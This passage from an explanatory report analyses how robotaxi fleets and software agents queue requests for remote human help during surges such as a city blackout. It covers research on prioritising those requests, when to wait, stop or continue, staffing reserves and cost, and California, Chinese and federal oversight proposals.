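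The same reasoning could apply to cars. A car behind a double-parked van may soon be able to drive on without help, while a car at a traffic light that has gone out will probably still need help. Helping the second car first could be better even if the first is blocking slightly more traffic.

Wang and colleagues also developed a method called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. For every pair of tasks, it calculates the extra cost of having the two share one person instead of each having its own. The software adds up these extra costs to estimate the cost of any plan, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate for the next period. On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its costs were 18% to 31% lower than those of three simple rules, such as always asking, or searching once and then asking.

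A city fleet would be a much harder case. On a personal computer, each decision took 6 milliseconds with 24 tasks and 44 milliseconds with 48. If the time kept growing about sevenfold with each doubling of tasks, one decision for 800 tasks would take more than two minutes, but 12 responders who each take 60 seconds to answer would need a new decision every five seconds. Faster computers or a rougher approximation might make decisions fast enough, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

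### How software could judge urgency

Any ranking needs an estimate of how urgent each request is. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a remote operation centre that automatically assesses each request by features such as urgency and vehicle type before placing it in a queue.

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that scores cars from 0 to 10, where 0 means the car's plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means there is an immediate danger. Each car sends a description of the lanes, nearby objects and its planned path. The description takes about 40 kilobytes, compared with roughly 25 megabytes for camera images, so the system could be useful when a blackout has weakened the mobile network. It reduced intervention failures by 19.9% compared with a general-purpose model that read the scenes as text.

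The score measures danger from the car's own plan, so a car stopped in front of a fire engine might get only a 5. Scoring could also be too slow. The model took 4.4 seconds per car on one processor, so scoring 800 cars one at a time would take nearly an hour. An operator would need many processors or would have to score cars in batches.

### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem for years. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) considered robots that sometimes get stuck and need help from one of a few operators. They gave each robot an index based only on its own state and sent operators to the robots with the highest indices. The method was close to optimal in simulations and avoided the huge calculation needed to plan for all the robots together.

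Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, added learning, so that each time a person helped one robot, the whole fleet's software could improve. At every time step, their method works as follows:

1. Software scores every robot and sorts them by priority.
2. A person who has just started helping a robot stays with it for a minimum time, to avoid constant switching.
3. Each free person goes to the highest-priority robot that has no helper.
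4. Robots with a score of zero get no help, even if someone is free.

Their best version sends help to stuck robots first, then to robots whose software is uncertain, then to robots at risk of getting stuck. Early in training it leaves stuck robots idle, because people's time is better spent demonstrating the task. The methods were compared on return on human effort, which measures how much the fleet accomplishes for the human time it uses. In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, this version achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods. Its advantage was small in a physical test with four robot arms and two people.

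Several assumptions limit what these results imply for driverless cars. The simulated supervisors were computer programs, all equally good and able to switch robots instantly. The robots worked independently, so one could never block another. One goal was to train the fleet, while an operator in a blackout mainly wants to clear the streets.

When the goal is training, ranking robots by uncertainty in a correlated surge may send all ten supervisors to robots in almost the same situation, and the fleet learns little from the last nine. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing robots one by one and counting only what each adds to those already chosen. The method also allows for unreliable connections. In simulations with 100 robots, it improved the return on human effort by up to 3.37 times. According to UT Austin Swarm Lab (2024), it is guaranteed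 to reach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible value. For a fleet at dark signals, the same approach would send responders to a varied sample of intersections, which would also help them decide whether one shared answer fits every intersection.

Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *IIFL* (2023) allows for supervisors who would act differently in the same situation. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) has robots bid for help, with higher bids when helping would also reveal how good the operator is. In *HELP* (2026), two people supervise twelve real robots. One only controls robots remotely, while the other watches the floor, resets robots and decides which ones need taking over. But *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) leaves to future work the case where several robots compete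 for one operator.

### Deciding whether to ask at all

Changing the order of requests in a queue does not reduce their number. Researchers have also studied when software should rely on its own answer because people are too busy. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses the simplest approach, which is to limit the number of cases each expert receives in each batch.

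Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, use the length of the queue instead. They studied social media companies, where software decides which posts human reviewers should check. Companies typically send a post to a reviewer if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. This overloads reviewers when many borderline posts arrive and leaves them underused when few do. In their method, a post joins the queue only if the expected harm a review would prevent outweighs the delay it would cause other posts. The software estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting.

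Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a chatbot that passes the questions it can't resolve to a person. The company can spend more on computing to raise the chatbot's chance of success. Their method uses the current backlog to set both that spending and the order in which the person takes questions. So far they have tested it only in simulations.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best policy for a language model that can either answer a question or send it to an expert. The system should send the question only if the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the harm from adding one more question to the queue, including the delay to later questions. As the queue grows, the system should accept less accurate answers from the model.

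### Stop, pull over or carry on?

A driverless car waiting for an answer has three main choices. It can stop in its lane, pull over, or continue carefully if no answer comes in time.

One argument for stopping is that a stationary car can't drive into anyone. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reasoning behind the minimal risk condition, and says it makes sense when a car has a mechanical fault or bad weather has impaired its sensors. Stopping is also reversible, unlike a collision, because a responder can restart the car. And the software doesn't have to judge its own reliability when it is least certain.

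However, as the rear-end collisions in Wuhan showed, stopping is safe only if everyone else can get around the car. Tandon and colleagues list cases in which others could not. In 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car.

Pulling over usually blocks less traffic, but the car needs a free space and a safe path to it, and a car in the middle of an intersection may have neither. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Pulling over can also injure someone. Tandon and colleagues include a 2023 case in which a driverless Cruise car, while trying to pull over, dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit.

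These cases come from news reports and public hearings, which rarely cover a stop that prevented a crash. They show that stopping can cause harm, but not whether it does so more often than driving on would.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Continuing without an answer is better than waiting if

p × H < c × W

where *p* is the probability that continuing causes harm which the answer would have prevented, *H* is the size of that harm, *c* is the cost of delay per minute and *W* is the expected wait in minutes. If *p* is 0.0001, *H* is 20,000 and *c* is 1, the expected harm is 2, so the car should accept an expected wait of up to two minutes.

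The limit changes greatly with the car's position and the chance of a mistake:

| Where the car waits | Cost per minute | Limit if p = 0.0001 | Limit if p = 0.001 | Limit if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the kerb, with little urgency | 0.1 | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| In a lane, blocking nobody else | 1 | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| In a lane, blocking five others | 6 | 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 33 minutes |

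Pulling over is attractive because it moves the car from the bottom row to the top row. A car that can reach the kerb safely can then wait much longer for a person's judgement.

*W* is the remaining wait, not the time already spent waiting. If the operator's computers show that the queue will take 52 minutes, a car with a two-minute limit gains nothing by sitting still for two minutes before it moves. If the car can't get this figure, a time limit is a reasonable substitute. Waiting until the harm from delay equals the expected harm from continuing, and then continuing, never does more than twice the harm of the best choice in hindsight. In the example, the car would wait two minutes and then go, for a total expected harm of at most 4, compared with 2 if it had left immediately.

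The simple rule counts only the delay caused by the waiting car, while Saketos and colleagues' version also counts the delay to others in the queue, which can be large. If 12 responders each take 60 seconds per answer, removing one request from the front of a queue of 600 gets each car behind it an answer about five seconds sooner and reduces the total delay by 50 car-minutes. During a severe backlog, their version therefore favours letting cars with a low risk of error continue.

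A car can also reduce *H* by driving slowly. A collision at 5 miles per hour involves one twenty-fifth as much energy as a collision at 25. But a slow car spends longer in the intersection, where others may hit it.

### Problems with the calculation

The rule puts injury and delay on one scale, although many people would refuse to trade one for the other. The result depends heavily on how the two are valued. If a minute's delay costs one dollar, a harm of 20,000 dollars might represent a minor collision. US government agencies value preventing a death at more than 10 million dollars. With *H* at 10 million and *p* still at 0.0001, the car should wait almost 17 hours. The people at risk may also differ from those who benefit. For example, a pedestrian at a dark crossing gains little when a robotaxi passenger gets home sooner.

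Delay can injure people too, so refusing to make the comparison doesn't avoid the problem. When a stopped car blocks an ambulance, both waiting and moving may risk a death. One compromise is to set a maximum error probability that can't be exceeded however long the wait, and to apply the rule only below that maximum. The operator would still have to justify the maximum.

A more practical weakness is that the car has to estimate *p* in conditions it hasn't met before. Experiments by Saketos and colleagues show that a model's confidence can be misleading. They had language models answer each question 20 times and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. On a set of medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and a smaller model only 68%. A policy that took this agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of their best learning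 method.

Their method starts by assuming that the model is unreliable and sends more questions to experts until there is evidence that it is reliable. This is necessary because the system gets no feedback on whether the answers it accepts are right. A fleet that stops asking for help at dark signals would have the same problem, since nobody would check its decisions unless they led to a crash or a complaint. Sending a small random sample of crossings to responders would keep the estimate of its reliability up to date.

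The cars can also share an error. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that their software handles dark signals well, with *p* at 0.0001, and a one in ten chance that an undiscovered flaw raises *p* to 0.05. The average *p* is about 0.005, which extends the two-minute limit to about 100 minutes. If 400 cars each decide to continue, probably none will cause harm, but there is a one in ten chance of about 20 collisions. A rule that each car applies separately, using 0.0001, does not account for that possibility.

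Wang and Rachev (2026) analysed these opposing pressures in *Operating Imperfect AI*. In their model, the level of risk at which the software hands a case to a person should rise as the queue gets longer and fall as the software becomes less reliable. A blackout can lengthen the queue and make the software less reliable at the same time. They also found that beyond a certain combination of demand and unreliability, no policy can meet the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely. Changing the time limit doesn't help then, and a fleet operator has to add people or take cars off the road. Their model measures errors and delays in money, so it doesn't resolve the objection about injuries.

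### Is a car that pauses in traffic really Level 4?

The choice of waiting behaviour may also affect a car's level of automation under J3016, a standard published by the engineering organisation SAE International. At Level 3, the software drives, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the software must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person taking over.

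Smith argues that a car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote assistance. But if it would "simply pause in an active lane of traffic" in a way a human driver would not, Level 3 arguably fits better. Before the blackout, he wrote that he didn't know what Waymo's cars do while they wait, and he thinks the December jams show why the question matters. He had spent four years trying to add a "floor", or minimum requirement, to the standard's definition of a minimal risk condition.

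Waymo could reply that its cars were stationary and stable, with their hazard lights on. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, so a pause of a few seconds wouldn't meet Smith's description, although one of several minutes probably would. Level 3 also fits poorly, because it assumes that someone can take over the driving, while Waymo's agents only give advice and the driver's seat is empty. A car that needs an agent's answer to get out of a traffic lane arguably falls short of Level 4, but it also lacks the human backup that Level 3 requires.

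Changing the label would not directly affect where cars stop, but regulators use the levels to decide which vehicles may operate without a driver. If the standard required a car to wait where it doesn't obstruct traffic, a company would have to show that its cars could do so even when nobody answered their requests for help.

### Software agents have more choices

A software agent can usually save its work and make progress on other parts of its task while it waits. In Wang and colleagues' procurement example, an agent that lacks the latest acceptable delivery date can still work out what each supplier would charge. It can also keep searching old orders for the date and withdraw its question if it finds the answer.

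Agents that can do other work while they wait, or withdraw a question, may do better to ask sooner. An agent with nothing else to do should often search for the answer first, because waiting for a person wastes its time. An agent with other work can ask at once and carry on. In one of Wang and colleagues' calculations, giving an agent one extra piece of work raised the chance that a person would have to answer its question from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number that people answer, even as it lowers the total cost. An operator that judged its agents only by how rarely they asked would miss both effects.

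Wang and colleagues tried their policy with real language-model agents on sets of four purchasing tasks. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than one that ignored the other agents. That figure is imprecise because each condition had only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost the same. The study did not test whether agents should continue without an answer, because its agents could not act on a guess.

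For many software tasks, a wrong guess does little harm because the agent can undo the step. One of the 2,000 invoice agents could assume that the new box includes tax and prepare the invoice, but hold the payment until someone confirms, because the company may not get the money back. If the guess is wrong half the time and a correction takes two minutes, guessing loses an average of one minute of the agent's time, compared with a wait of up to ten hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes a similar distinction between low-risk, reversible actions, which automated rules can handle, and actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have serious effects, which people still review.

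When requests arrive faster than people can answer them, *SARC* (2026) lists refusing the action by default as one option, along with adding staff or blocking that type of action entirely. Refusal works well when an agent asks to delete files, because the files stay where they are, but when an agent needs approval to restart a failed payment service, every refusal prolongs the outage. A step that looks reversible may not stay reversible for long. If other agents use a provisional invoice in a tax return before anyone corrects it, reversing the invoice entry still leaves the error in the return.

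## How much spare human capacity should operators keep, and who should check it?

In the invented city with 800 cars, 12 responders are enough on an ordinary day, but answering promptly during a power cut takes about 68. Shared answers and better waiting behaviour would narrow that gap but not close it. The operator can pay extra people to be on standby, call them in from home, or borrow them from other work or other companies. It can also take cars off the road until its existing staff can cope.

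### Paying for people who are rarely needed

The simplest reserve is 56 extra people on duty around the clock. At a hypothetical 30 dollars an hour each, they would cost 14.7 million dollars a year. Waymo's cars averaged about 19 rides a day each in February 2026, and at that rate the reserve would add about 2.65 dollars to the cost of each ride. If the city had one five-hour blackout a year, the extra people would have work for 0.06% of their paid hours.

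Sharing the reserve across cities makes it much cheaper. An operator in ten such cities, with one pool of 83 responders, needs about 52 more to handle a power cut in any one city. The extra responders would add about 25 cents to the cost of a ride. But a software change that had the same effect in all ten cities would raise the load from 67 to 533, far more than the combined 135 responders could handle.

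On-call staff cost less because they earn a full wage only when they work. The queue grows while they log in, however. In this table, 12 responders work alone from the moment the signals fail until the other 56 join them:

| Time for on-call staff to log in | Cars standing still by then | Time from the power cut until the queue is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 180 | 10 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 390 | 26 minutes |
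| 30 minutes | 540 | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 610 | 76 minutes |

Most cars that get stuck do so in the first half-hour, so on-call staff need an early alarm and a fast way to start work. These staff should also live outside the city they serve, since a blackout could cut off their power and internet.

An operator can train people in other jobs to answer one simple type of request, such as a confirmation check at a dark signal. People whose usual work can wait a day, such as software testers, would be a better choice than passenger support staff, because the December blackout overloaded the support telephone line too. They would need regular practice, because someone who answers these requests twice a year may be slow.

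Electricity companies lend each other repair crews after storms, and robotaxi companies could try something similar. Lending responders would be difficult because they would have to learn another company's screens and rules, and they would see how a competitor runs its fleet. A blackout would also strain every fleet in the city at once, so the help would have to come from companies operating elsewhere. Tow trucks and roadside crews would be easier to lend, and they would have been more useful in Wuhan, where the cars mostly needed moving.

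Parking cars has the same effect on the queue as adding people. In the invented power cut, a responder can answer 60 requests an hour and each moving car sends four an hour, so one responder can support 15 cars and twelve can support 180. The operator could avoid the overload by parking the other 620 beforehand. If each ride earns 20 dollars, parking them for ten hours would lose about 100,000 dollars in fares. The single-city reserve costs as much as doing this about 150 times a year, and one city's share of the ten-city reserve costs as much as doing it about 14 times a year.

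Parking the cars is therefore the cheaper protection against a few storms a year, if a forecast gives enough warning, as it did for Waymo in November 2026. This comparison doesn't count the effect on passengers, some of whom most need a ride in bad weather. For a surprise such as the substation fire, an operator needs a shared reserve or cars that can operate without one.

### Averages that hide a surge

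A ratio such as Waymo's 70 agents for about 3,000 cars is a poor guide to what happens in a surge. The hypothetical pool of 120 people for 8,000 cars always has about 67 cars per responder, but the wait is about a minute after a power cut in one city and 52 minutes after a software change in all ten cities.

Average response times are no better. Over a year with one five-hour power cut, the fleet of 800 cars would send its 12 responders about seven million requests. The responders would answer only about 3,600 of those during the power cut.

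| Measure | Result for the invented fleet |
|---|---|
| Cars per responder | 67 |
| Average time to an answer, whole year | 32 seconds, compared with 30 in a year without a power cut |
| Share of the year's requests answered during the power cut | 0.05% |
| Average time to an answer in the worst hour | 52 minutes |
| Most cars the team can support at dark signals | 180 |
| Time to clear the queue once power returns and traffic is normal | 40 minutes |

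A company could truthfully report that it answered more than 99.9% of requests promptly, even in a year when most of its cars were stuck for an afternoon. So a regulator that wanted to know about surges would ask for the figures in the last three rows of the table.

The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance objects that California's 120-second threshold for counting long stops leaves out shorter stalls, which can still cause long tailbacks when traffic signals are out and drivers are unsure whose turn it is. A lower threshold would include more of these stalls, but also many ordinary pauses in traffic.

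A company learns what its worst hour looks like only after something has gone wrong, but it can measure its capacity beforehand. Waymo could use simulated cars to replay the requests of 20 December to its agents, at the rate the original requests arrived, and record how long each one waited. A two-hour test with 68 people takes 136 hours of work. The test should be unannounced, because managers who know the date can put extra people on duty. It also needs harder variations, because a replay would not show how agents would cope with an earthquake that had damaged the roads and the mobile network as well.

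### California's 30-second rule

AB 1777, a 2024 California law, covers how emergency officials can reach a driverless-car company. According to Plural Policy, which reproduces the legislature's summary, each car must have a two-way voice device that lets officials nearby talk to a remote human operator. The law also requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), from the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, describes an early version that required the line to be open whenever a car was on a public road. That version also required the remote operator to be able to disable the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directed.

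The state regulations that accompany the law require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their approval on 28 April. KQED attributes the 30-second limit to AB 1777 itself, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. The DMV is phasing in some of its regulations on other dates. There seem to be no public figures on how often companies have met the limit since July, so it is unclear whether a 53-minute hold like the one in December could happen again.

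Operators can meet the rule with few staff. Even if San Francisco's dispatchers had spent all 156 minutes of their December hotline calls talking, the work would have filled only about half of one person's time over the five hours. By the Erlang C formula, three people assigned only to these calls could have answered about 98% of them immediately, though that share would have been lower if the calls came in clusters.

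The rule covers calls from emergency workers, not requests from cars, so a company could comply fully while its cars waited an hour for advice. It could also make the cars wait longer by moving responders to the telephones. In the invented power cut, taking two of the 12 responders off the queue would lengthen each car's wait from 52 to 65 minutes. Even when a responder answers a call promptly, the car may still need a roadside crew to move it.

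The regulations also affect surges more directly by letting local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. That limit applies only to sending the instruction, and a car that is stuck behind others or waiting for an answer may be unable to leave. Closing a whole district could also send hundreds of cars into the surrounding streets.

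The regulations set qualifications and training for remote assistants and require companies to report when their cars become immobilised. The DMV's summary doesn't mention a minimum number of assistants or a time limit for answering a car. But according to the summary, the department can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather when public safety requires it. A regulator could use this power to similar effect by limiting a fleet to the number of cars that its responders had supported in a test.

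The DMV has shown that it will restrict operations. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, it barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November 2026. It acted because cars had entered construction zones and because of an incident involving highway patrol vehicles, not because of a shortage of responders.

### Would a fixed ratio be better?

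Some California legislators have proposed regulating the number of responders directly. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes SB 1246, a bill by Senator Dave Cortese on remote staff, local technicians and emergency procedures. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, apparently of the same bill, the proposal would require at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles at all times, and would require a technician to reach the scene within ten minutes of an accident or a first responder's request.

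For the invented fleet, that means 267 responders instead of 12. On an ordinary day, each would be busy for about a minute and a half per hour. During the power cut, they would have ample time. If all 800 cars asked for a 60-second answer at once, the last would get it in three minutes. At 30 dollars an hour, the extra staff would add about 12 dollars to each ride.

An inspector can check a ratio of staff to cars by counting people, without access to confidential records. But a ratio would require the same staff from a company whose cars seldom request help as from one whose cars request it constantly, which removes a reason to improve the software. A limit on waiting times in a tested surge would let each company choose whether to add staff, run fewer cars or reduce requests. The ten-minute rule for technicians covers broken-down cars, which can't be moved by advice alone. Technicians would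 struggle to meet it in gridlock unless they were stationed nearby.

### The utilities commission's rulemaking

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless passenger services, opened proceeding R.25-08-013 in August 2025 to write new rules for them. CPUC (2025) described it as the successor to an earlier proceeding that had left some issues unresolved. After the blackout, the proceeding's judge asked the companies and the city what had happened and what the commission should do about it.

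San Francisco asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority. As SFMTA set out in February 2026, the city wants the state to require each company to:

- write an emergency plan suited to the size of its driverless fleet, and consult public agencies on the draft;
- give local authorities the number, duration and location of its cars' stops when they request them;
- test the plan with those agencies in discussion exercises and, on request, on the road;
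- update the plan as its fleet or service area grows.

It makes sense to scale the plans to the fleet because, when many cars need help for the same reason, the spare staff required grow in proportion to the number of cars. The city is also considering events much worse than a blackout, such as an earthquake, which could start fires through gas leaks and destroy roads that fire engines and evacuees need. Stopped cars could then block the remaining routes. Even on 20 December, the fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% more than average, so its crews had little time to move cars.

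Discussion exercises show who should call whom and whether the telephone numbers work, but they don't measure how quickly agents can clear several hundred requests. Measuring that takes a test with real responders and realistic demand, which the city's list doesn't specifically include.

Waymo replied that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission should address in this proceeding. It pointed to its new alert for dark signals, its system for marking blacked-out regions, and an incident team with more than 100 years of combined public safety experience. These are real improvements, and the company has strong commercial reasons to avoid a repeat. It may also make sense to leave emergency rules to the DMV, since two agencies could impose conflicting requirements. But an incident team coordinates a response and doesn't necessarily answer the cars' requests, so its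 experience is not evidence of how many requests Waymo can handle at once.

The two sides disagree most sharply about data. When Waymo released its count of 1,593 stoppages, it said the disclosure was voluntary and did not waive its claim that routine stoppage data are confidential. The city replied that people have a strong interest in basic facts about cars stopped on public roads, and asked the commission to list the types of data that companies must normally disclose.

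As a compromise, operators could give emergency planners the full records and publish totals a few months later. Planners need details such as whether cars tend to stop outside a particular fire station. Waymo worries about competitors using its data, but they would learn little from an old citywide total. Waymo might still object that public-records requests could force the city to release the full records. Its case for confidentiality is weakest for measures of emergency capacity, such as the longest wait during a surge, because these reveal little about its ordinary business.

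The commission has so far focused on other matters. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions from older rules, the return of suspended permits, disclosure of where and when cars may operate, airports, and vehicles built without driver controls, but not disaster planning. The proposal could not take effect without a vote, which could be held no earlier than 8 October. On 30 October, KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* described the commission as still adopting new rules.

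If the DMV suspends a company's permit, its permission to carry passengers lapses too. Under the proposal, the company would have to show the commission's staff that it had resolved the problem before getting that permission back. If the suspension had followed a surge of help requests, staff could ask for the results of a test.

In August the commission approved Waymo's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). San Francisco had told the commission in February that companies cooperate best with local agencies while a permit decision is pending. If San Francisco is right, the state gave up some of its leverage by approving the expansion before any disaster-planning rules were in place.

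### China's draft standard

China has drafted a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems that covers what a car must do when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. According to 凤凰网科技, the car must then rely on its own systems to take reasonable action and can't leave the problem to remote staff. Drafters completed the standard on 16 June 2026 and submitted it for approval, which was still pending when the site described it on 9 July.

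A rule like this reduces the number of spare responders a fleet needs, but its effect depends on how officials interpret it. The cars in Wuhan might have complied unless the standard excludes stopping in a fast lane, since their strategy for a lost connection was reportedly to stop where they were. It is also unclear whether a slow answer counts as a failure of remote assistance. Agents in San Francisco were still replying, but much later than usual, so a rule that applied only to a complete failure might not have changed what the cars did. A time limit after which the car must treat the answer as missing would cover both slow answers and complete failures.

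China's pause on new licences after the Wuhan stoppage lasted several months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations had resumed by 23 July. A national pause puts pressure on the whole industry to check its systems, but it also penalises companies whose cars had kept running. China's pause ended before Baidu had published a cause, so outsiders can't judge whether the underlying problem was fixed.

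### City, state or federal oversight?

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup for a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman said regulators should require a company that mishandled a blackout to prove it could handle an earthquake. Both would add permit requirements once a fleet passes a certain size.

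Shared reserves strengthen the case for federal oversight. The invented operator with 135 people for ten cities could satisfy each city separately that it had enough staff for a local power cut. If two cities lost power on the same day, there would be work for 160 people and the pool would fall behind. Only a regulator that sees the whole pool can tell that several cities are counting on the same people. The problem also applies to a real operator, since Waymo's agents serve cars in many cities from a single pool.

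Local officials have a different advantage, since they know the streets and deal with the stopped cars. Smith describes them as among the best informed and least empowered people in the field, and argues that first responders are in effect subsidising the companies. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for developers, regulators and local officials to plan together for emergencies. The plans would cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, roads blocked by driverless cars, and public dependence on those cars. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee recommended similar scenario planning for transport, but the government has since disbanded the committee.

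Pressure for local powers is growing in California. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that transport officials in San Diego called for more control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. If every city wrote its own staffing rules, a company would have to meet dozens of them with a single pool of staff. Cities could more usefully set the test scenarios and take part in the tests, while a state or federal agency checked the staffing and enforced the result. The United States has no federal staffing test of this kind, so for now California's DMV is the agency best placed to start one.

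### What would carry over to software agents?

Most of these measures would be easier to apply to software agents than to cars. The operator can pause agents without blocking traffic and test its staff with practice questions sent at a high rate. It can also introduce a new form or permission to a few agents at a time, which limits how many can ask for help at once, much as parking cars does.

The right amount of spare staff depends on the deadline. If the 2,000 invoice agents all ask about the new form at 9 am and the bank's cut-off is 4 pm, the desk has seven hours to do 100 hours of work. Fifteen people could do it, so the desk of ten needs five trained colleagues from the accounts department for the day, provided that routine questions can wait. The company has no reason to keep those five idle for the rest of the year. But when agents are repairing a computer outage, engineers who take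 half an hour to log in may be too late.

Public reporting is harder to justify for late invoices, which mainly hurt the company and its suppliers. The company's own auditors could run the test, and customers who depend on the service could ask for the results in their contracts. Outside checks are easier to justify when delays harm people who never chose to rely on the agents, which could happen if a bank's software held back thousands of wage payments. The bank's regulator could then ask for the same figures that would be useful for cars: the most simultaneous requests the staff have handled in a test, and how long the last one waited.

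A version of the hotline rule would also be useful, because a customer whose payment is stuck needs a way to reach a person that doesn't depend on the agent's request, especially if the fault has stopped the agent from sending one. But as with cars, a bank could answer every call within 30 seconds and still leave the payments in the queue.
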